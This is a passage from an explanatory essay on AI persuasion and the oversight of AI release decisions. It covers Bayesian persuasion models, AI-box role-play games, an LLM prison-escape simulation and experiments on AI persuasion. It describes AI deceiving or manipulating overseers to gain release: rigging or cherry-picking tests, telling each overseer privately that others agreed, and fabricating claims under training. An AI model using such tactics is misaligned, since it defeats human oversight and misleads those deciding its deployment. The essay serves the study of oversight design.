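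The theory also assumes that the sender is the team's only source of information. At a threshold of 0.5, a pass leaves the team exactly undecided, so even a little more evidence can change its decision. Suppose an outside evaluator catches one unsafe AI in five and never fails a safe one, and the sender designed its test without knowing about the evaluator. Unsafe releases then fall from 30 per 100 to 24.

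If the sender did know about the check, it could loosen its own test so that 54 per cent of unsafe AIs pass instead of 43 per cent. Thirty unsafe AIs would then get through both tests, the same number as without the check. In this example, a check that the sender can plan around helps only if it catches more than four in seven unsafe AIs. A weaker check helps if the team chooses it after the sender has settled on its test.

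The team's starting probability matters just as much. If the team believes 40 per cent of such AIs are safe when the true figure is 30 per cent, the sender can let two-thirds of the unsafe ones pass. The team then releases 77 of every 100 AIs, and 47 of those 77 are unsafe. An AI that also writes the team's summaries of past incidents could influence the team's starting probability before any test.

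Economists have also modelled how people depart from Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula, due to Grether, that raises the starting odds to one power and the strength of the evidence to another. Both powers are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. A team that gives too little weight to the starting odds, with a power of 0.5, would release 76 AIs in 100, of which 46 are unsafe. A team that instead gives too little weight to the evidence, also with a power of 0.5, would release 43, of which 13 are unsafe. The first team would release many more unsafe AIs than a team that follows Bayes' rule, and the second would release fewer.

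A more basic difficulty is that the theory needs a list of all the possible states of the world. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, in an essay also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, expects that in most cases nobody could write one. "Safe" and "unsafe" are a drastic simplification, since an AI may be safe for one use and dangerous for another, and the team may never have thought of the fault that matters.

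### How language models behave in these games

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory to design a test of AI persuaders. One language model, the sender, tried to persuade another, the receiver, to support a claim taken from collections of online debates and opinion research. The receiver gave its view on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Across 475 cases, the strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, raised support by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62 points. Cheng and You also trained a small model by rewarding it for successful persuasion, which increased the support it gained over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

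Some of the results fit the theory, which predicts that a receiver firmly opposed to a claim at the start should be hard to persuade. Gains were generally larger when the receiver began with medium or high confidence in the claim. But the set-up gave the sender the true state before it wrote anything and didn't commit it to a rule chosen in advance, so the game was closer to cheap talk than to Bayesian persuasion.

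The receivers weren't fully rational either, as Cheng and You acknowledge. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved one receiver by 0.23 points and another by 1.48. If the seven answers cover roughly equal ranges of belief, a sender could raise a perfectly rational receiver's average answer by at most one point, by moving its belief just far enough to change its answer to the next one up. A shift of 1.27 suggests that the receiver failed to allow for the sender's motives, unless the claims were better supported than it had first assumed. Forty-five people reviewed 149 of the conversations, and their ratings suggested that the receiver's changes of view were broadly reasonable. That is some reassurance about the simulation, but the reviewers weren't being persuaded themselves.

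Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as senders in the cheap-talk game. The models knew the truth, their own bias and how the payoffs worked. They nearly always stated the true number plus their bias rather than a vague range, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The four reasoning models could often produce the correct ranges once they knew how many there should be, but none adopted that strategy unprompted. These results offer limited reassurance, because vagueness would have lowered the models' payoff against the receiver in the study. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show what these models would do where vagueness would raise their payoff.

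Training can also make a model less honest. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small models acted as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. They were rewarded for raising the belief of another model, the juror, that the defendant should be convicted. Training against a sceptical juror raised the number of invented claims from about one per case to more than six. The juror started at a probability of 0.1 and ended, on average, at about 0.96. If 0.1 had been the right starting point, a juror who updated correctly would still have averaged 0.1 after hearing the arguments.

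Some of the fabrications weren't deliberate, since the trained models sometimes failed to recognise them as false. Teaching the models to spot fabrications barely reduced their use of misleading or coercive tactics. Penalising those tactics directly cut them by more than half, but also made the models less persuasive. A safety team therefore has a reason to get test results from logs it controls, because the theory assumes a truthful sender and a real model may not be one.

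### Several overseers

Requiring more than one approval should make a bad release less likely. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of misleading each of three overseers. Its chance of being released then depends on the approval rule and on whether the overseers form their views separately.

| Approval rule | Overseers judge independently | All rely on one AI-written report |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 20% |
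| Any two are enough | 10.4% | 20% |
| Any one is enough | 48.8% | 20% |

The first figure is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2. The last figure in the same column is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 1 minus the probability that all three resist. With a shared report, the three overseers are right or wrong together, so it makes no difference whether the rule requires one, two or three signatures. Even if they rely on a shared report only one time in ten and judge independently otherwise, the failure rate when all three must agree more than triples, from 0.8 to 2.7 per cent.

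Kamenica and Gentzkow's method extends easily to several people if they all see the same public evidence, but not if they care about one another's choices and the sender can speak to each of them in private. For example, an AI that talks to three overseers separately could tell each one that the other two have already agreed.

### Repeated attempts and chosen evidence

Joint approval also helps against an AI that keeps trying. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of misleading a single overseer, fifty independent attempts will succeed at least once 64 per cent of the time. If every attempt had to mislead three overseers independently, with the same chance for each, the figure would be about 0.04 per cent. A single team that has refused forty-nine requests should also be suspicious of the fiftieth, but fifty employees who each receive one request and don't know about the others would have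 no such reason for suspicion.

The same arithmetic applies to tests. Suppose a safe AI always passes a test and an unsafe one passes only 2 per cent of the time. A team that starts with a 30 per cent estimate that the AI is safe should raise it to 96 per cent after seeing one pass, if that was the only test run. But suppose the sender could run fifty independent versions of the test and report a single pass. An unsafe AI would then pass at least once 64 per cent of the time, so the team should raise its estimate only to 40 per cent. If the threshold for release is 50 per cent, the team should release the AI in the first case and refuse in the second, even though it sees the same report in both.

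This is why a rational overseer should ask who chose the evidence and what else they could have shown. The team could find out which of the two cases it was in by picking the tests itself or by having every test registered before it starts. People don't reliably allow for how evidence was chosen on their own. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which receivers sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes discounted information too heavily. A team that went as far as ignoring everything a biased sender supplied would hold back all 30 of the safe AIs.

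## Role-played conversations in which an AI asks to be released

In the mathematical model, a rational safety team ignores an AI that can only assert its own safety. In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to an online mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky reported an attempt to show that real people might give in. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had been arguing with people who wanted to keep any very advanced AI on sealed hardware, with only a text link to its programmers. He expected an AI far more intelligent than humans to talk someone into letting it out, but the others answered that they could always say no. So he played the AI in conversations with two people, and both let him out.

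In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people should ideally create the first advanced AIs inside a simulated world that nothing could leak out of, and study them there before giving them any access to ours. He concluded that this ideal is unattainable, because an AI has to affect people to be useful to them, but he thought confinement could still help with earlier and weaker systems. He also wanted to stop information leaking in, since an AI that understood human psychology could work out what would make people release it. Today's language models have no such barrier, because their makers train them on vast amounts of human writing.

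In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed boxing as a way to limit what an AI can do, as opposed to shaping its goals. The EA Forum's entry on boxing, which cites the book, defines it as arranging a powerful AI's environment so that the AI interacts with the outside world as little as possible. Any such arrangement has a weakness if the AI can talk to someone who is able to release it.

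### The rules of the game

Yudkowsky and his first two opponents agreed on only two rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. He wrote a fuller set afterwards. The gatekeeper, who alone can release the AI, must keep talking for the agreed time but can resist by any means, including bad logic, dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The AI's player may lie, but can't offer the gatekeeper money or anything else outside the game, or make real threats. Only a knowing, voluntary release counts, so the AI's player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released.

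Some of these rules help the AI. The person playing the AI decides the result of every test in the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can say the AI has supplied one, and the gatekeeper can't reply that the cure killed the patients. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the player will say that a week has passed. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends or a simulated committee.

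The strict definition of release helps the gatekeeper. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI hasn't won even if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucracy, checking with imaginary colleagues and announcing that the law forbade certain tests, until the AI's player ran out of time and lost. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had let it put microscopic robots into the atmosphere, each of which was a release in the broader sense.

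### Who won

Yudkowsky played five games and got out three times. In each of the first two, he would have paid the gatekeeper a small sum if he had failed. Later, as he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first of three such games, lost the next two and stopped playing. He wrote that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

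The GreaterWrong reference page *AI boxing containment* lists another 26 games in which Justin Corwin played the AI. Corwin set no time limit and approached people himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. Many, but not all, of Corwin's gatekeepers released the AI.

A player called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013 and later beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins, that game and one that Tuxedage played as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage had tightened the rules for the game against SoundLogic so that the gatekeeper could no longer browse other websites or answer everything with a single letter. Tuxedage then played the two highest bidders among the many people who wanted a game, to find out whether the win was skill or luck. Tuxedage lost to both, including Alexei, who had said beforehand that it isn't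 that hard to say no.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game between the writer, Datawitch, and a housemate, Ra. Datawitch had told Ra that it was impossible for a gatekeeper to lose to someone of roughly equal ability. They played from separate rooms with no money at stake. The game ran well past the two-hour limit, and Datawitch gave in.

Players reported the stakes in eight of these games:

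| AI's player and gatekeeper | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Nathan Russell, March 2002 | $10 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| Yudkowsky and David McFadzean, July 2002 | $20 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| Yudkowsky and three later gatekeepers | Thousands of dollars | One release, two refusals |
| Tuxedage and Alexei, 2013 | $300 to play, rising to $750 in all if released | Refused |
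| Tuxedage and a second bidder, 2013 | A similar arrangement | Refused |
| Ra and Datawitch | None | Released |

Gatekeepers gave in every time they had $20 or less to lose, but in only one of the five games where they had hundreds or thousands of dollars to lose. The gatekeeper who gave in during that game later said he had planned to ignore the money because he was curious about the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

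That may be right, but the opponents changed along with the stakes. Yudkowsky's policy had been to play only people who wanted to use boxes to contain advanced AI and who said they couldn't imagine how an AI might persuade them. He thought the people who offered him thousands of dollars were just curious. Small stakes don't guarantee a release. One reader of Datawitch's account recalled playing gatekeeper against a friend in about 2015 and winning easily.

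### What the results are worth as evidence

Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His five gatekeepers had all volunteered, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three releases out of five would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

The published record also depends on who reports a game. Another reader of Datawitch's account, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered how many others had never written up such a predictable result. If the AI's player won only 5 games in 100, and players wrote up every one of those wins but only a tenth of the losses, the AI would win about a third of the published games. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that releases were rare exceptions.

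Secrecy makes the individual games hard to judge. When someone on the mailing list asked to see the first two conversations, Yudkowsky refused because he thought readers would say the same approach wouldn't have convinced them. This is reasonable, since someone who can resist the approach that worked on one gatekeeper might still give in to another approach. One of the two players in Datawitch's game gave a different reason for secrecy, saying that the conversation would have been different without the expectation of privacy. A few logs are public, and AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists one from a game between players called MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

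Without a log, however, outsiders can't tell whether the AI's player bribed the gatekeeper, or whether the gatekeeper agreed to pretend. A gatekeeper who worries about dangerous AI also has a motive to lose, because a release makes a better warning than a refusal. Even an honest gatekeeper may resist less if he half wants the AI to win. As a compromise, one reader suggested that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions about it, such as whether the gatekeeper gave in to help the cause. A third person read the log of Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic, but confirmed only that the players had followed the rules. Hal Finney, an early reader of Yudkowsky's rules, proposed questioning the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that others could see how firmly he meant to refuse.

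A gatekeeper may also be acting a part without meaning to. Both players know that a human is playing the AI and that nothing will happen if it gets out. The gatekeeper may then agree to release it because they think the person in the story would give in, or because they think the other player has earned it. Neither reason is strong evidence of what the same person would do with a dangerous machine.

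SoundLogic's answers after the game suggest that at least one release was more than a polite concession. SoundLogic said that the wish to release the AI had lasted quite a while, though after a fair bit of thought the decision no longer seemed right.

Using a human player could bias the results in either direction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that models are now more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation, so a person may be a weak stand-in for an advanced AI. But nobody told the participants in those experiments whether they were talking to a person or a machine, while a gatekeeper knows from the start that the other side wants something and may be lying.

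### Whether one release is enough

Yudkowsky defends the game as an answer to a narrow claim. People had been telling him that they couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to make them release it against their will, and he wrote that the purpose of the game was to show that they were wrong. The sample size hardly matters for that purpose, because one genuine release refutes the claim that nobody would ever release the AI. A release won by an ordinary human refutes it more convincingly than one won by a superhuman AI would.

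This works if at least one of the releases was sincere. It seems unlikely that every gatekeeper in several unconnected groups was pretending, so the strong claim is probably false. Most people who design safeguards don't need the strong claim, but they do need to know how often a trained employee with something to lose gives in. The games can't show whether that is once in three attempts or once in ten thousand.

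Below Datawitch's account, two sceptical readers offered to bet that they would win as gatekeeper. One would stake $10,000 against an opponent's $1,000, and the other offered similar terms. At the first reader's odds, someone playing the AI would make money on average if their chance of winning were better than one in eleven. That reader predicted that nobody would accept his offer. He suspected that gatekeepers lose because they don't care enough about winning, though he allowed that a real superintelligence might succeed.

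Datawitch replied that the game is easier for the gatekeeper in other ways. It lasts a few hours instead of a whole career, the opponent isn't superintelligent, and the AI can't escape by any other route. If humans playing the AI sometimes win despite this, that is at least weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

Longer contact can also work against the AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people followed a deceptive model's advice less often over repeated rounds, once they had seen that it was unreliable. An overseer who works with a model for months would have the same chance to learn this, if the model's errors come to light.

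### An overseer who can wait and ask others

A real overseer could also end the conversation. One reader of the bureaucratic game said he would respond to most things a confined AI might say by thinking about it overnight and consulting some other smart people. The game doesn't allow this, which removes the protection that most organisations would think of first. Three overseers who judge independently and must all approve a release are much harder to mislead than one, because the chances of misleading each are multiplied together. In 2002 Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among possible variants, including one in which the AI could speak to each member in secret, but said he didn't have time to run them himself.

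Another reader pointed out that prisoners and guards play something like the AI-box game all day and that prisoners rarely talk their way out. Prison guards have supervisors, colleagues and locked doors that a single guard can't open, so the prisoners' failure is better evidence of the value of these arrangements than of the guards' willpower. The comparison also holds only if the prisoner is no cleverer than the staff.

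The game is also unrealistic in a way that favours the gatekeeper, because the right answer is always no. A gatekeeper can win by typing "no" for two hours without reading anything. An overseer who did that at an AI company would block every safe and useful model, and the company would soon replace them with someone more accommodating. Real overseers have to listen, because some of the systems that ask for more freedom should have it.

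In practice, companies did not isolate their models. Datawitch noted that OpenAI and Google connected theirs to the internet within months of launch, and another reader thought this was the only way to pay for the research. A third replied that the claim behind the game still matters, because people at the leading companies read what a model writes and decide whether to approve the model for wider use. This reader added that many of those people probably think nobody could talk them into a mistake.

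### A prison simulated with language models

Researchers can run thousands of such conversations if they replace both people with language models. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) did this in *I Want to Break Free!*, using a setting inspired by the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuse ended it. One model instance played a guard whose goal was to keep order, and another played a prisoner who wanted either to escape or to get an extra hour in the yard. The guard was abusive, respectful or given no personality, and the prisoner was rebellious, peaceful or given no personality. Each conversation had 19 messages, with the guard speaking first and last, and human readers judged whether the prisoner had succeeded.

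The study covered five models and 2,000 conversations. Two of the models, Mixtral and Mistral2, failed to keep to their roles in most of theirs, for example by speaking as the other character, so the researchers dropped them. The other three gave these results:

| Model | Won yard time | Escaped | Never tried to escape | Escaped, among those who tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 65% | 3% | 91% | 37% |
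| Command-r | 51% | 5% | 68% | 16% |
| Orca2 | 23% | 7% | 48% | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the unrounded figures behind the two columns before it. Escapes were rare largely because most prisoners never asked. When a Llama3 prisoner asked, the guard gave in more than a third of the time. These percentages are rough because the whole study produced only about two dozen escapes. Most successful prisoners got what they wanted within their first three messages.

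The guard's personality, which the researchers set with a short written description, strongly affected whether the prisoner succeeded. Compared with conversations in which neither character had a set personality, a respectful guard facing a peaceful prisoner roughly tripled the odds of success, and an abusive guard cut them by about three-quarters. These figures cover both goals and exclude prisoners who didn't try.

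The study by Campedelli and colleagues is weak evidence about human overseers, because a model playing a guard has no job to lose, has no victims to imagine, and cannot go home and think. The researchers say they were interested in how AI agents treat one another and weren't trying to replicate human dynamics. Their results are more relevant to a company that lets one model approve another's requests, though the models they used are now old.

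Simulated people are better substitutes for real people in some other kinds of research. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review, describes a project that used more than 19,000 AI personas to repeat experiments from 45 published studies of media and communication, and reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects. Each persona responded to material that the researchers supplied. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested models on nine experiments from operations management and found that the models did worst where several agents had to interact. A conversation in which an AI and a gatekeeper bargain over release is much closer to those interactive experiments.

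Nobody seems to have published the obvious next experiment, in which a current model asks human gatekeepers to release it. A good version would recruit the gatekeepers instead of waiting for volunteers, and would give some of them a night to think or a colleague to consult. It would also include AIs that deserve to be released, and pay gatekeepers for distinguishing those AIs from the rest, so that they couldn't win by refusing every request.

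## Experiments on how far AI moves ordinary people

Researchers have tested AI persuasion far more on members of the public than on political leaders or the people who decide whether to release an AI. These experiments cover politics, factual questions and charity. The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities released in June 2026. It includes four experiments and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

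### AI against skilled human persuaders

In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an unidentified human or AI persuader, and then rated it again. There were ten proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

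| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The first three groups took part in the first experiment, and the canvassers took part in the third. The tournament had started with 1,154 people. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had won a world championship. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

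None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did as well as the AI did on average. The highest estimated effect for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. Some would probably have changed their answer anyway, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48 per cent. The participants also had little at stake, because changing their minds did not affect the policy.

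The researchers then brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

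In the first experiment, debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. The lead may therefore depend on the live chat format. A human expert with a week to prepare can also supply dozens of facts, so the AI might have less of an advantage in a written briefing.

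AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. It was 5.4 points for someone better informed than three-quarters of the participants, and 7.0 points for someone better informed than only a quarter. A safety researcher knows far more about AI testing than most survey participants know about British policy, so the lead might be smaller still for safety researchers. It would take separate experiments to find out whether officials and experts respond like the public.

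Most of the effect faded within five to ten months of the conversations. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to roughly zero. A party that wants votes next spring would therefore have to keep talking to people. Fading matters less to someone who wants a minister's signature, because the effect needs to last only until she signs.

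### What makes the AI persuasive

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers allowed for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. This is a correlation, and slowing the AI also made it seem less understanding and less enjoyable to talk to, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference in persuasive effect.

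An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied the models and their instructions directly. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
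| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 points for openly available models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

The second row is a form of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned from general text. Ordinary post-training also matters. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were thought to be the same size but differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

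Picking the best of several drafts raised one small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Many models of this kind can run on a laptop, so restricting access to the largest models would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from building a persuasive model.

Instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or draw out personal experience worked less well than instructions to give information, and some worked less well than no advice. This is a little reassuring, since listeners can check facts. However, the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, David Rand, one of the senior researchers, explains that a model that has to keep adding facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts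 making them up, and that misleading information isn't more persuasive in itself.

People seem to be poor at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied. A safety team would do better to ask a model for its three strongest pieces of evidence and check each one than to read 37 pieces and form an impression.

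Other experiments only partly support this account. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, models talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models relied more on facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques, and they changed voters' preferences between candidates more than video advertisements usually do. Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

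Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. After a conversation with an AI, support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state tuition fees was 20 percentage points higher than in a control group. A campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5 points. The instruction to give information, which they copied from the earlier study, made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models much less so. With GPT-4.1, the average gain in support across two issues fell from 17 points to 13. A safety test that tried only one set of instructions could therefore underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

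### Whether falsehood persuades as well as truth

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after an AI argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

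| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The instructions allowed the model to lie in every row except the third. On average, models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, but large changes were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

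Telling GPT-4o to stick to accurate arguments cut its ability to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds, partly because in some conversations the model began listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The models raised belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, as the minister's briefing did with her aide's missed meetings.

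A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to cooperate. It tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, and usually argued against it instead, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Refusals like this would hinder anyone trying to use the model to mislead a minister. They give no assurance that a misaligned model would be honest, because it might refuse a user's request to lie and still lie for its own purposes.

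False beliefs were easy to reverse. People believed the theory less than they had at the start after a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. But the correction came straight after the first conversation, from researchers who knew which claims were false. In the minister's office, someone would first have to find out that the assistant was wrong.

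People were also more cautious about repeating a false belief than about holding one. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory greatly reduced the number of people willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it produced much smaller and less certain increases. Such caution slows the spread of a rumour among the public, but it could also keep a minister from being corrected, because colleagues can't refute a suspicion she keeps to herself.

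### When people stop following the AI

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet swayed people more than human persuaders did, even though the humans earned money when they succeeded. Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader pushed them towards the right or the wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right. With Claude as the persuader, they got 82 per cent right when it argued for the correct answer and 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78 and 62 per cent.

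On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, and this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 60 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for other people. The same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference.

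People could learn this only because they already knew some of the answers and Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time. The politician in Rushing's story has no such series of obvious errors to learn from.

An AI also persuades people less when they are suspicious of its loyalties. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT tried to correct it truthfully. Before the conversation, some of them read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leading politicians. This reduced the persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent. The people who read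 the warning wrote more and argued back more, so they weren't just ignoring the AI.

Nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's persuasive effect remained after the warning. The warning worked by telling people that the AI favoured their opponents, which few leaders would believe about an assistant their own staff had chosen. And because ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, suspicion in this experiment made people more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

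Another common worry is that an assistant might flatter a minister by telling her that her first instinct is right. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investments to support for public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before making the final choice. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together if they used the AI than if they decided without it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82 per cent expected the reverse.

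Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the AI's facts and counterarguments. When they made the AI more flattering than usual, it brought opposing sides together less. That fits their explanation, because people would then be allowing for too little flattery. The result is reassuring about ordinary assistants, whose flattery is familiar, but less reassuring about a slant that users have no reason to expect.

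Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. A minister who relies on an AI assistant every day might well belong to both groups, so these results don't show whether she would be easier or harder to persuade than the average participant.

### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether AI could change what people do with their money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while 18 human canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1,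 and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they did with it.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Talking with an AI for an average of seven minutes raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

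The researchers found no clear correlation between how much the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing, either across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment or across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few combinations and strategies to compare, they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16 points, while an approach that let the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 24.

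Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. To get a minister to approve a plan she already favoured, an AI might therefore need only to persuade her to act, and a test of how far it could change opinions would not measure this. The comparison is limited because signing a petition has almost no consequences for a participant, whereas a minister may have to defend her signature in parliament.

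Advice from an AI doesn't always change behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, and the AI as more trustworthy and more rational. They nevertheless chose to give similar amounts:

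| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Unlike the fundraising AI, this one had instructions to advise people and no instruction to raise donations. The amounts it suggested averaged about £37, and those human advisers suggested averaged £36. In 87 per cent of conversations it endorsed what the person was already planning, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

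When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but it didn't press that view on anyone in conversation. A model's stated preference is therefore weak evidence of what it will try to get people to do. The contrast with the fundraising experiment also suggests that the danger depends more on whether an adviser, or somebody directing it, is pursuing a particular result than on how convincing the adviser seems.

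### Persuading people to choose an AI policy

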